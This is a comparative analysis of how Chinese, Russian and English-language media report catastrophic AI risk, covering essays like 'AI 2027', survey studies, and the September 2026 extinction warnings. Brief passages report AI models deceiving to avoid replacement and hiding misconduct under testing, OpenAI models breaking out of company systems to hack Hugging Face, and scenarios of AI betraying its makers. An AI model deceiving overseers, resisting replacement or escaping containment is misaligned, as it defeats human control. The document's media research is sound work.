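The most detailed evidence on Chinese discussion of catastrophic AI risk comes from *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026), published in May in the online magazine AI Frontiers. Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical who reads Chinese, did the research during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The study covers 61 mainland Chinese sources that discuss four Western essays, all of which predict superintelligence within a few years.

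| Essay | Main argument or subject | Chinese articles | Estimated readership | Share mentioning US-China competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner | The United States should stay ahead through an AI version of the Manhattan Project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | Not given |
| "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | States may deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | Not given |
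| "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | A scenario in which the United States and China race to superintelligence | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 60% |
| "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | The main dangers of powerful AI and how to defend against them | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 18% |

Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. A view counts the same whether someone finished a long translation or closed it after the headline. Some readers may also have come for reasons other than AI risk. "Situational Awareness", for example, attracted a second wave of articles about a year after publication, when Aschenbrenner's hedge fund reported high returns.

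Duff found the best articles on AI Era and Synced, two WeChat accounts that specialise in AI and have millions of followers each. Large finance and technology outlets, such as Sina Finance and the Chinese financial news provider Wall Street News, covered all four essays extensively. State-affiliated organisations showed much less interest. The Paper, a state-owned news site in Shanghai, ran articles on "AI 2027" and "The Adolescence of Technology", and a state-backed think tank discussed "Superintelligence Strategy".

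About 52 of the 61 sources, or 85 per cent, took no position on the essay they described. Duff nevertheless calls the coverage serious and sympathetic. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, AI Era described the coming power of AI as a sword of Damocles hanging over humanity. It also called Amodei "gentle and elegant" (translated), even though he wants the United States to restrict chip exports to China and considers the Communist Party a threat to the world. A neutral summary of a frightening essay can still alarm readers, but it is not evidence that Chinese journalists agree with the warnings.

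Chinese financial journalists also interview Western safety researchers. In *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First*, Jin (2025) interviews the British computer scientist Stuart Russell for the financial news outlet Yicai during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Russell asks developers to put safety ahead of building ever more advanced systems that nobody can see inside.

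Duff's study covers only four essays, all by Western writers, and most of the readers already followed technology. Duff sorted the sources alone and doesn't report a check by a second coder, so agreement between coders can't be calculated for the 85 per cent figure. The sample includes only sources that discuss one of the essays, so it can't show how much Chinese media as a whole cover catastrophic risk.

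Duff concludes that China has no coherent state-led account of transformative AI, which leaves room for Western ideas. The variety of the articles supports this conclusion, but the sample contains very few state outlets, where such an account would be most likely to appear.

Duff's and van Noort's findings appear to conflict, but both can be right because they studied different material. Van Noort watched what a state broadcaster showed foreigners before ChatGPT's release, on a website that China blocks. Duff read what mostly commercial outlets wrote in Chinese for Chinese readers, up to five years later. Van Noort also searched for AI in general, while Duff began with essays about superintelligence.

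### What the translations leave out

Competition between the United States and China is central to all four essays, according to Duff, but only 43 per cent of the Chinese sources (about 26 articles) mention it, mostly in passing. These include roughly a dozen articles on "AI 2027", four on Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" and, by subtraction, about ten of the 19 on the other two essays. The share is much lower for Amodei's essay than for the other three, possibly because it names the Communist Party as a threat. Another possible reason is that a writer can more easily drop one danger from a list than one of the two competitors from a story about a race.

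AI Era's article on "AI 2027" included a shortened timeline that left out everything about China. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025), a study of nine items from the first days after the scenario's release, translates this timeline in full. Its eight entries run from the world's most expensive AI in late 2025 to the end of 2027, when humans have only months left to control their future. In the original scenario, Chinese spies also steal an American model and a Chinese AI betrays its makers. A reader of the shortened version would learn that humanity may lose control, but not that the race between the United States and China makes both cut corners on safety.

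Some Chinese writers left out or reworded the references to the Chinese authorities in Amodei's essay. Silicon Star GenAI, a technology account, wrote about people misusing AI to seize power without saying that Amodei had the Chinese government in mind. A headhunting firm replaced "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) with "large state entities" (translated). Wall Street News published a nearly complete translation that kept Amodei's general discussion of how authoritarian governments might misuse AI but left out the paragraph singling out the Party, his main example.

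### Who decides on the cuts?

Duff thinks individual writers and editors probably made these cuts, not the state. The original essays remain freely accessible in mainland China, and some Chinese sources discuss what the essays say about the country. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage* offers a similar explanation. State censors concentrate on material that could mobilise large numbers of people, and few people read the first articles about "AI 2027". Writers would still have reason to censor themselves, since they could lose their accounts or worse.

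The variety of the cuts also suggests that editors made their own decisions. If an official had ordered them to remove mentions of the Party from Amodei's essay, they would probably have done so in much the same way. Instead, one outlet deleted a paragraph, another invented a euphemism and a third used general terms. This is not conclusive, because officials can order a removal and let editors choose the method. Access to the English originals does not rule out an order either, since the authorities could tolerate a long English website that few people read and still object to a popular Chinese translation.

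The 61 articles are also not fully independent of one another. Several early ones said "AI 2027" had 76 pages, when it had 71, which suggests that their writers copied from one another. The AI Era article with the shortened timeline appeared first on WeChat, then on Sina Finance and finally on the state-owned The Paper, so readers on all three platforms saw the same cuts, whoever made them.

Even if writers and editors made the cuts, fear may not have been their only reason. Duff suggests that technology readers care more about what AI can do than about geopolitics, which might also explain why "Superintelligence Strategy" attracted so few articles. Some editors may have found the essays insulting to China and thought their readers would too. The cuts in the Wall Street News translation are the hardest to explain by lack of interest or space, because the translator kept almost everything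 else. Self-censorship is the most likely explanation there. The cuts in AI Era's eight-line timeline could have several causes. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage* lists a cautious author, editorial guidance, a publisher's rules and a direct order as possible causes for the mainstream version of that article, and rightly warns against reading too much into a single case.

### Zhihu, Bilibili and the blogs

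Users of discussion platforms are franker. A Zhihu thread about "AI 2027" had more than 155,000 views and at least 36 answers within about two weeks, and many contributors had evidently read the English original. Several objected that it was hostile to China. One asked why former OpenAI employees hated China when, by that user's figure, Chinese immigrants made up 28 per cent of the company. Others dismissed the essay as "semi-science fiction" (translated) or suspected that it was meant to influence American policy. One user, though still critical, took it more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had proved accurate. Contributors also debated whether alignment was as hard as assumed in the essay.

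Amodei's essay drew still more attention, with nearly 280,000 views on Zhihu by Duff's count. One user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in the back of a car whose front wheels have gone over a cliff. Such comments show that some Chinese readers share the fear of losing control of AI, but the people who answer questions about AI forecasts on Zhihu are not typical of the Chinese public.

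Some of the frankest writers had tiny audiences. One contributor to Juejin, a site for programmers, called "AI 2027" a science-fiction article and then retold nearly all of it, including the race, the theft of the American model and the passages about Taiwan. Two weeks later the post had 24 views. The blogger Liu Wei discussed the same theft but lightly disguised China as *Dongda* (东大, literally "East Big"). *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage* suggests that Liu may live outside China, because WordPress blogs like his are hard to run from inside the country.

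On the video site Bilibili, someone posted the first 46 minutes of a three-hour podcast with two of the essay's authors. Later parts of the podcast covered the race with China and misalignment, and *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage* interprets their omission as an editorial choice. This is weak evidence, because the clip would be the same if the uploader had just tired of writing subtitles.

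### Harms that newspapers discuss freely

Most Chinese criticism of AI concerns jobs, fraud, privacy and children. The best known of the 23 influential investigations that Sixth Tone describes was about delivery riders. Others examined dating apps that taught users to click on the "right" profiles, and companies whose software monitored and managed their staff. The researchers found three main complaints, none of them about catastrophe: that machine logic was invading human relationships, that apps turned everyday life into data, and that people were losing control over their own time and work. *Scrutinizing Algorithms*, the academic article on the same investigations, describes the journalists as critical of many aspects of algorithmic systems.

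Their freedom had limits. Unlike American and European media, Chinese media seldom followed new regulations closely before officials announced a decision. Media pressure helped curb facial recognition at hotel check-ins, but investigations were more likely to bring change when they matched what regulators already wanted. Most of the investigations Sixth Tone cites were about companies, so they don't show how much journalists could write about the state's own use of AI.

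Education is another safe subject. In October 2025, *China Youth Daily* devoted an opinion page to made-up answers from chatbots, biased data, privacy, and students who rely too heavily on AI. On that page, Hu (2025) argued that people now need "data literacy", the ability to understand and evaluate data as well as use it. In the overseas edition of *People's Daily*, Wang Meihua (2026) worried that pupils who let AI do their homework would lose the habit of thinking. Wang compared ready-made answers to bread someone else has chewed, which feeds people but doesn't build their muscles.

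These subjects can also take over articles that are supposed to be about catastrophe. In May 2023, Shen (2023) devoted a page of the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily* to the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI who had just left Google. Shen quoted an open letter whose signatories called on laboratories to pause work on the largest models for six months and asked whether humanity should risk losing control of civilisation. Shen then wrote that the signatories' real fear was that AI would strip human life of meaning and break up social relationships, not that it would become smarter than people. Shen went on to discuss phishing emails and voice cloning, and mentioned a science-fiction story by Liu Cixin in which humanity dies out because it never makes mistakes.

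Some Chinese scholars regard talk of superintelligence as hype, as do critics in English-speaking countries. Yang (2026), a philosopher of technology at Fudan University, writes that the industry uses the media to promote visions of superintelligence, and that some colleagues dismiss the idea as a new sales pitch or a form of entertainment. Yang accepts that the industry's stories can do harm, but thinks that focusing on them distracts from what superintelligence would mean for human existence.

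### How newspapers treat Chinese scientists who warn of extinction

Several respected Chinese scientists have warned publicly of extinction or catastrophe from AI. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) named the three Chinese signatories as Zhang Yaqin and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng has since become the most visible of them in the press.

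Zeng had already signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, and Shen's page in *Wenhui Daily* included an interview with him about his reasons. He told Shen that companies were rushing into large models while few people explained how to prevent the dangers, and that even six months would not be enough. He also said the threat from AI mattered as much as climate change and might be more urgent. The main article beside the interview was calmer. In it, Liang Zheng of Tsinghua argued that there was no need to worry too much, because engineers had put brakes on cars before selling them widely and were still adding safety features a century later. A manager at a company that sells AI security tools recommended better detection of AI-generated content.

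In *AI会灭绝人类?* (2023; translated: "Will AI Exterminate Humanity?"), published a few weeks later, the state-owned *Global Times* asked three experts, Zeng, Chen and Li, about the extinction statement. Zeng argued that AI could threaten human survival in two ways. A future superintelligence might regard people as ants and compete with them for resources, though he thought this was manageable if research began at once. He worried more about present-day AI, because it doesn't understand life and death and might make a fatal mistake that people fail to notice in time. Chen Jie, chief scientist at a cybersecurity company, called extinction a distant worry for now and wrote mostly about fraud, hacking and jobs. He also warned that AI could become uncontrollable if it learned to keep thinking without human prompts. Li Zheng, a think tank researcher, focused on unemployment, fake information and greedy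 investors.

In January 2026, *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, gave a page to an interview with Zeng and included no sceptic. In *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) (translated: "Why Is the World Paying Attention to Superintelligence?"), Zeng told Peng Fei, a commentator for the paper, that the central risks were failed alignment and loss of control. He said that some current models had used deception to avoid being replaced, and had hidden misconduct when they recognised they were being tested. The usual way of training models, in which people rate their answers, would probably not work for a superintelligence, he said. He added that he would rather slow down a little than lead humanity into irreversible danger.

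*Global Times* republished the interview on its website, and in February China Daily published an English version as *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry". The English version kept the possibility of catastrophe and the call to slow down, but dropped the mention of deceptive models and the sentence that named failed alignment and loss of control as the central risks. An editor may have cut these passages to save space. Still, the version for readers in China was the stronger one, which is some evidence against the suspicion that Chinese state media discuss AI safety mainly to impress foreigners.

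*China Daily* added its routine disclaimer that the views weren't necessarily its own. It printed the same words in March above *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), an interview about AI agents with Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

The interview in *People's Daily* also fitted the official line on who was to blame. Peng said that some developed countries were pursuing superintelligence with the accelerator pressed to the floor. Zeng replied that countries with advanced technology had a special duty to prevent reckless development, and recommended China's AI governance proposals to the world. Readers learned that superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, but neither Peng nor Zeng mentioned a Chinese company or discussed whether developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba should slow down.

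Chinese scientists have also made appearances with foreign partners. In April 2026 Zeng and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua public policy scholar, took part in Bernie Sanders's panel on existential risk. According to Duff, several Chinese websites carried a prominent commentary on the panel that stressed the senator's fears and his proposal for a treaty like the Cold War nuclear agreements. That month Zhang Yaqin and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, also met Yoshua Bengio and other scientists in London. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the research institute that Zhang founded, publicised their joint warning that people with limited technical skills could have some state-level cyberattack methods within a year.

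Zeng shared a page with sceptics in 2023 and had an interview of his own in *People's Daily* in 2026. This suggests that the party press has become more willing to print warnings of catastrophe, but the evidence is only a few articles about one scientist. *People's Daily* also still gives its most prominent space to the benefits of AI, as its August front page shows.

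## How do Russian media write about catastrophic AI risk?

Popular Russian outlets mostly present AI as a useful tool and as a field in which Russia must not fall behind. They also print warnings that AI could wipe out humanity, sometimes as short reports of what someone in the West has said. Several teams of Russian researchers have studied this coverage, but nearly all measured general attitudes to AI or the subjects of articles. Only one team counted loss of control separately. Their figures stop in 2024, before coverage surged in 2026.

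### How often loss of control comes up

The only count comes from *Информационные технологии в восприятии россиян* ("Information Technologies as Perceived by Russians"), by the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a university in Moscow, and the polling company ROMIR. HSE and ROMIR (2024) collected a million messages about technology, 750,000 of them unique, from social media and online news outlets. The researchers used a language model to identify the most common fears, checked randomly chosen messages by hand, and ended up with 22 topics.

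| Fear | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Professions will disappear | 36.3% |
| Human creativity will decline | 12.8% |
| Technology will endanger lives | 8.3% |
| AI will escape control | 7.3% |
| AI will replace teachers | 6.2% |
| Machines will rise up | 3.8% |
| War | 1.1% |
| Malicious use of AI | 0.2% |
| 14 other topics | 24.0% |

HSE and ROMIR describe AI escaping control and machine uprisings as versions of the "Terminator" scenario. The two topics together account for 11.1 per cent of messages. But the topic of escaping control includes cases with only moderate consequences for humanity, so the 3.8 per cent for uprisings is closer to the share of messages about extinction. Messages about AI-designed viruses may be counted under danger to life, war or malicious use, much as they may fall under other topics in Allaham's study.

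The 7.2 per cent for existential risk in Allaham's study includes extinction, so the nearest Russian equivalent is 11.1 per cent, not the 7.3 per cent for escaping control. The Russian shares add up to 100 per cent, which suggests that each message was counted only once, so Allaham's count of individual statements (3.5 per cent) is a fairer comparison. By that measure, the Russian share would be about three times as high, but social media could easily explain the difference, because the Russian figures count posts by ordinary users, including jokes, the same as newspaper articles.

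The published summary doesn't give the dates of the messages either. ROMIR's *Practice vs. Panic* describes a second annual round of the project, again with media analysis, so the project may eventually show a trend.

### Officials praise AI and some experts warn about it

Puzanova, Tertyshnikova and Pavlova (2024) studied who speaks about AI in the news. Their article, *Технологический дискурс в российских СМИ* ("Technological Discourse in the Russian Media"), covers three of the most popular news sites: RIA Novosti, *Komsomolskaya Pravda* and Lenta.ru. They searched the sites for "artificial intelligence", "neural network" and "algorithm", and collected 708 passages that expressed an attitude to AI. The passages date from January 2021 to 1 January 2023, so ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that period.

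| Speaker | Passages | Positive about AI | Most common frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 283 | 83% | National security and development |
| State | 214 | 99% | National security and development |
| Business | 195 | 98% | Efficiency and profit |
| Russian Orthodox Church | 16 | 44% | Ethics and morality |

Of the passages, 647 (91 per cent) were positive. The team sorted every passage as either positive or negative, which probably made the coverage look more opinionated than it was. It also counted Russian and foreign speakers together. One of the business passages, for example, came from a story about Bill Gates's investment in a company that designs drugs with AI.

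None of the five frames was about catastrophe. The closest was "source of social consequences", which mainly meant job losses and made up 7 per cent of the passages that the team assigned to a frame. Puzanova and colleagues report that some experts spoke of the destruction of humanity, and they quote a few. In a Lenta.ru article of August 2021, one expert worried about handing military strategy to AI. The expert argued that soldiers are trained to distrust the enemy and strike first, and would pass these habits on to artificial strategists, which could then drag humanity into a nuclear disaster. Puzanova and colleagues don't say how many such passages they found.

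The tone of coverage is also a poor measure of how much danger it describes. In May 2021 Lenta.ru reported a claim from the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, that Russian combat robots could fight on their own and so save soldiers' lives. Puzanova and colleagues list this among the advantages that officials saw in AI, but a campaigner against autonomous weapons would read the same passage as a warning.

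The Church was the only group that criticised AI more often than it praised it, though 16 passages are too few for a reliable percentage. Its speakers called the technology "soulless" and "devilish" (translated). In October 2022 RIA Novosti reported that Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Church, had warned against transhumanism, which he described as an ideology that would replace the human person with AI. He feared that a "surrogate" (translated) could completely supplant the real human being. His concern was what makes someone human, and he didn't predict that machines would kill anyone.

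Puzanova and colleagues conclude that the news paid little attention to the risks of AI, often exaggerated the threats it did mention, and left out others. The problems they name are disinformation, inequality, biased algorithms and data leaks. Their criticism resembles the complaint of English-speaking critics that talk of doom draws attention away from present harms. But 91 per cent of the passages in the sample were favourable, so praise must have taken up far more room than talk of doom.

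People who work in Russian media appear to share the optimism. In an HSE survey, 86.9 per cent of media and communications professionals thought AI offered Russia more opportunities than threats, and 85.3 per cent thought Russian AI lagged behind that of the leading economies. Editors who hold both views have a good reason to run stories about Russia catching up.

### Danger in the popular press, regulation in the business press

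*Mediatization of Artificial Intelligence Concept in the Russian Language Media Discourse* (Ilyinova and Kochetova, 2024) compares the business outlets *Kommersant*, *Vedomosti* and RBC with Lenta.ru, *Komsomolskaya Pravda* and the weekly *Argumenty i Fakty*. It sorts 243 articles published up to 2023 by theme, using categories adapted from a study of the British press.

Business and popular outlets both wrote most about what AI does well, which was the theme of 61 of the 136 business articles and 46 of the 107 popular ones. The theme "impending danger" appeared in ten popular articles and no business articles. If those ten had been spread at random over the whole sample, the chance that all of them would be in popular outlets would have been about 1 in 4,700. The difference is therefore probably real, provided that the researchers chose the articles fairly.

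However, "impending danger" is much broader than catastrophe and includes job losses, fake news and AI's effect on the climate. According to one article, AI could flood the media with propaganda, take people's jobs and lead to a non-human mind able to outwit us. A Lenta.ru article went further, reporting that specialists feared problems threatening "life on Earth as such" (translated). Ilyinova and Kochetova don't count how many of the ten went that far.

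The danger articles averaged about 800 words, compared with 285 for popular articles on AI's benefits, and so contained nearly a fifth of the words in the popular sample. These figures are approximate because some totals in the study don't add up, but they suggest that counting articles understates how much a regular reader of the popular press would have read about danger. More than half of all the articles had no more than 300 words, which leaves little room to explain why a chatbot might be dangerous.

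Only the business outlets had articles mainly about regulation, seven in all. Ilyinova and Kochetova think this coverage indirectly acknowledges people's fears and presents them as a manageable problem. That may be true of some articles, but their regulation theme also includes copyright, which has little to do with fear of AI.

### Telegram channels

In *Медиаобраз феномена искусственный интеллект в новостных Telegram-каналах* (translated: "Media Image of Artificial Intelligence in Telegram News Channels"), Goncharova, Lipatova and Napreenko (2025) studied four Telegram news channels with more than three million subscribers each. One belongs to RIA Novosti. The other three, Mash, Topor Live and Pryamoy Efir, exist only on Telegram and mix news with entertainment to varying degrees. The study covered all 212 posts from 2024 that contained the phrase "artificial intelligence", about half of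 them from RIA Novosti.

The first analysis used software that labels the tone of a sentence. It rated between 82 and 90 per cent of the material on each channel as neutral and made some odd mistakes. For example, when RIA Novosti reported that Putin had called Moscow's results in using AI against crime "stunning" (translated), the software marked the sentence as negative, probably because it contained the words "fight" and "crime".

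The researchers then read the sentences themselves and judged whether each made AI look good or bad. At RIA Novosti, 40.6 per cent made it look good and 20 per cent made it look bad. The figures were 47 and 10.5 per cent for Topor Live, and 35 and 8.9 per cent for Pryamoy Efir. The published shares for Mash add up to only 77 per cent, so they are best ignored. Of the other three, the state news agency RIA Novosti had the highest negative share, which suggests that state media don't only praise AI.

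The bad news was mostly about fraud, fabricated information and job losses. A fourth theme was AI that people can't control or predict. RIA Novosti wrote in one sentence that AI might get out of control and in another that it might help create new biological weapons. Both sentences concern catastrophic risk, but Goncharova and colleagues put them in the same theme as a Topor Live post about a Tesla owner who complained that his car's autopilot had nearly killed him. They give no separate figure for any of the four themes, so their study can't show how often the channels discussed catastrophe.

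In a follow-up, *Социальное конструирование медиаобраза феномена «искусственного интеллекта»* (translated: "Social Construction of the Media Image of 'Artificial Intelligence'"), the same researchers (Goncharova et al., 2026) counted words in posts from the same year and used software to find groups of words that tend to occur together. "Russia", "Russian" and related words appeared 109 times across the four channels, and "international" 13 times. In RIA Novosti's posts, BRICS, the group of countries that includes Russia, China and India, came up 22 times and Putin 21 times. Nine of the ten themes identified on that channel concerned government, international relations or security. The tenth was ethics and *bezopasnost* in the use of AI.

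### "Strong" AI in the language of the press

Journalists can make AI seem powerful without saying that it is dangerous. Severskaya and Turkina (2024), of the Russian Language Institute in Moscow, studied this in *Искусственный интеллект в современном медиадискурсе* ("Artificial Intelligence in Modern Media Discourse"), using press texts from the Russian National Corpus, a large searchable collection of Russian writing. The phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared 12 times as often in the media as in other kinds of text. Leading Russian outlets published 1,250 to 1,500 news items about AI each month in 2023.

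Severskaya and Turkina sorted the ways journalists portray AI into three types. "Strong" AI can think and is aware of itself. "Weak" AI can't do this but can solve creative tasks, and "personal" AI has something like feelings and memory. They found that the strong version clearly dominated, though they published no percentages. Their main evidence is that journalists usually make "artificial intelligence" the subject of the sentence and write that it makes decisions, plans, creates programs and masters creative professions.

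This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a sentence can have AI as its subject and still describe an ordinary tool, as in "AI helps doctors find tumours". Goncharova's team found many such sentences on Telegram and concluded that the dominant image of AI was a helper. Severskaya and Turkina didn't measure talk of extinction or loss of control, and left the overlap between AI and risk for later research. Galichkina's *Conceptualization of Artificial Intelligence in Russian Media Discourse* (2024) examines the ideas, images and values that Russian media attach to AI, but isn't designed to count warnings.

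Puzanova and colleagues also noticed that the press often compares AI favourably with people. They think this is harmful because readers may assume that AI is objective and free of its developers' prejudices, and may find it harder to see who is responsible when something goes wrong. If a newspaper writes that "AI refused the loan", few readers will ask which bank chose the software. The same habit could affect how readers understand a catastrophe, because a story in which AI "decides" to escape leaves out the company that built it and the engineers who could have stopped it.

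### Warnings from the West

On 1 September 2022 RIA Novosti published an article headlined "The West describes an 'accidental' scenario for the start of nuclear war" (translated). The expert it quoted thought that if AI ever destroyed humanity, it would almost certainly do so by accident. For example, people might program a computer to bring about world peace, and the computer might hack government systems and launch every nuclear weapon, because without people there would be no conflicts. This is a standard illustration of an alignment failure. RIA Novosti reported it intact but attributed it to the West in the headline.

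Longer articles can present both sides of the debate through foreign experts. On 13 July 2024 the popular science site Hi-News.ru published *Нейросети уничтожат человечество. Правда или нет?* ("Neural Networks Will Destroy Humanity. True or Not?"). The article (Sokovikova, 2024) introduces a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that asked AI experts, specialists in existential risk and successful forecasters how dangerous AI was. It cites Stephen Hawking, Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky as worried about AI, and Rodney Brooks, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun as sceptics. The article summarises the dispute fairly, though none of these seven people is Russian.

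These examples reveal little about self-censorship, unlike the Chinese articles on "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay. Nobody has compared a set of Russian retellings with their English originals, as Duff did with Chinese ones, so it isn't known whether Russian editors remove passages critical of their own government.

### Reassurance, robot uprisings and sovereignty

Experts who appear in Russian news tend to be reassuring. Puzanova and colleagues found that, as a group, they saw AI as a means of progress and thought competent design could avoid the obvious risks. In December 2024 RIA Novosti reported on the first Russian textbooks about AI for pupils in years 5 to 9, which the publisher, Prosveshchenie, said would explain why AI was "not a threat, but a helper" (translated). In *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and a major AI developer, said that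 AI would develop together with people.

On 9 March 2021, RIA Novosti quoted a futurologist who expected superintelligence by 2070. Citing a mathematical proof, the futurologist said humans would never be able to control it. It would develop faster than people and without them, but it would look after them as if they were pets and wouldn't let them fight wars. The headline said that superintelligence could turn a person into a "kitty" (translated). The article made this future sound rather comfortable, although a permanent loss of human influence counts as an existential catastrophe under the broader definitions.

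Other articles treat the danger as a joke. In 2024 Mash wrote that "a small robot uprising" (translated) seemed to have begun. Goncharova and colleagues cite the line as a rare case of a channel portraying AI as a soulless machine, though their software classified it as neutral. Some of the 3.8 per cent of messages about machine uprisings in the HSE and ROMIR data may also be jokes.

The most political theme is *technological sovereignty*, a country's ability to develop and control important technology without relying on others. On 15 December 2022, RIA Novosti reported that Putin had called for strengthening it, saying that replacing imported goods was not enough and that Russia had to lead in vital fields such as AI. Two weeks earlier, the agency had covered his view that Russia's place in the world, its sovereignty and its security depended on its results in AI. Lenta.ru quoted him as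 calling AI a matter of the state's "security and survival" (translated). In this framing, the danger is that the Russian state might not survive if it has too little AI.

Ilyinova and Kochetova found that inevitability, necessity and competition were the three main arguments in articles about AI's future. *Komsomolskaya Pravda* reported a short version of this reasoning from Putin, who argued that nobody can prevent progress in AI, so Russia should make sure it leads. These arguments leave little room for slowing down, because anyone who accepts that AI is coming regardless will think a pause would help foreign rivals. American opponents of a slowdown make the same argument about China.

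### Russian writers who take extinction seriously

Some Russian writers were worried about human extinction long before the mass media wrote about chatbots. The best known is Alexey Turchin, who has published books in Russian on global catastrophes and translated work by Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He and David Denkenberger also wrote a classification of catastrophic AI risks for the journal *AI & Society*, which covers dangers at different stages of AI's development, including ones that don't require superintelligence. Volunteers connected with the rationalist movement, a community interested in clear thinking and the dangers of AI, run LessWrong.ru, a Russian-language site with translations of Yudkowsky's essays. Russians who don't read English can therefore still find the detailed argument that AI could cause human extinction.

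None of the studies shows how much attention these writers get in the mainstream press. Puzanova and colleagues sorted speakers by the kind of institution they represented, so Turchin would be counted as an "expert" alongside generals, economists and doctors. Goncharova's team counted how often the channels named Putin, but gave no such figures for scientists. The Hi-News.ru article discusses extinction at length without naming any Russian thinker, but one article can't establish that this is normal.

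The Russian studies identify no scientist with a position in the press comparable to Zeng Yi's in China. Russia may have no such figure, or the researchers may not have been looking for one. Someone could find out fairly easily by collecting Russian articles about extinction from AI and listing the experts they quote, with their nationalities and employers.

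## How did the three presses report the extinction warnings of September 2026?

In the second week of September 2026, outlets in all three languages reported that people who build AI thought it might kill everyone. Because the outlets quoted the same few people, often from the same social-media posts, their articles are easier to compare than the studies of earlier coverage.

### What happened

The warnings followed two events in July. OpenAI's models broke out of the company's systems and hacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. The same month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government for rules to slow development. *The New York Times* gave this background in an article on 9 September. Cowhig's *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026) reproduces the opening of that article beside a Chinese report.

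Geoffrey Hinton gave the first warning. Vesti, the news site of Russia's state broadcaster, reported on 7 September that he had told *The Times* of London that humanity could disappear if people lost control of AI more intelligent than they are. He thought it extremely unwise to build superintelligence before scientists agreed that people could control it. His warning came a day before a Labour MP was due to introduce a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain.

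On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a large model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the danger but carried on because they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Coxon hoped American laboratories would agree to limit how fast they developed AI, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

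Two senior colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years above 10 per cent, and wrote that the company did not yet have a solution for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who works there on ways to supervise very capable AI, wrote that extinction could come within a few years. Axios reported the three researchers' fears the same day.

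On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, according to Zhou (2026) in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*. His slogan was "pace the frontier". *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a Bloomberg column by Catherine Thorbecke reprinted in The Straits Times, pointed out that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, which was rare. President Trump opposed a slowdown.

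### The English-language press

*The New York Times* began soberly, with a headline about alarm over "acceleration" and opening paragraphs that mentioned "doomsday scenarios" but gave more room to hacking, missing safeguards and calls for a slowdown. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* was also restrained. Zeteo, a left-wing American site, was blunter and listed nine experts who thought AI could kill everyone "very soon". Local television stations also covered the story. For the Scripps network, Brown (2026) reported in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that people in the industry said AI could exterminate humanity within the decade.

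Some American conservatives suspected a campaign. In *What's Behind the Current Anti-AI Propaganda Campaign?*, published on the site Hot Air, Strom (2026) promised to explore the motives behind it. Allaham's team had found that right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones. One headline can't show that the American right has changed its mind since 2024, but it does show that distrust of the people who give the warnings also exists outside China.

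### The Chinese press

*Global Times* published its report on the evening of 9 September, and Guangming Online, the website of another Party newspaper, carried it the next morning. The report retells Axios's coverage and quotes Coxon, Hubinger and Marks at length. It also repeats some American critics' suspicion that AI companies are hyping their products to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that favours dominant firms. It then gives Axios's reply that insiders had sounded increasingly alarmed over months of conversations. The report includes no comment from Chinese experts, although in 2023 the newspaper had asked three about extinction.

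Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, but *Global Times* replaces it with "in the future" (translated), both in its headline about AI destroying humanity and where it quotes him. It also tells readers twice that the researchers were not describing an imminent high-level threat. An editor may have wanted a calmer tone, but the evidence for deliberate softening is weak, because the report keeps "within this decade" (translated) in its first sentence and leaves Hubinger's 10 per cent figure unchanged.

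Commercial outlets went further. In *Anthropic研究员因担心AGI失控而辞职* (translated: "Anthropic Researcher Resigns over Fear of AGI Losing Control"), published on the business site Huxiu, Yin (2026) wrote that Coxon had chosen Anthropic for its reputation for safety but left convinced that even the most careful company could not develop human-level AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Yin also mentioned that new Chinese competitors had added to the pressure on American laboratories, an exception to Duff's finding that Chinese writers often dropped China from Western stories about an AI race.

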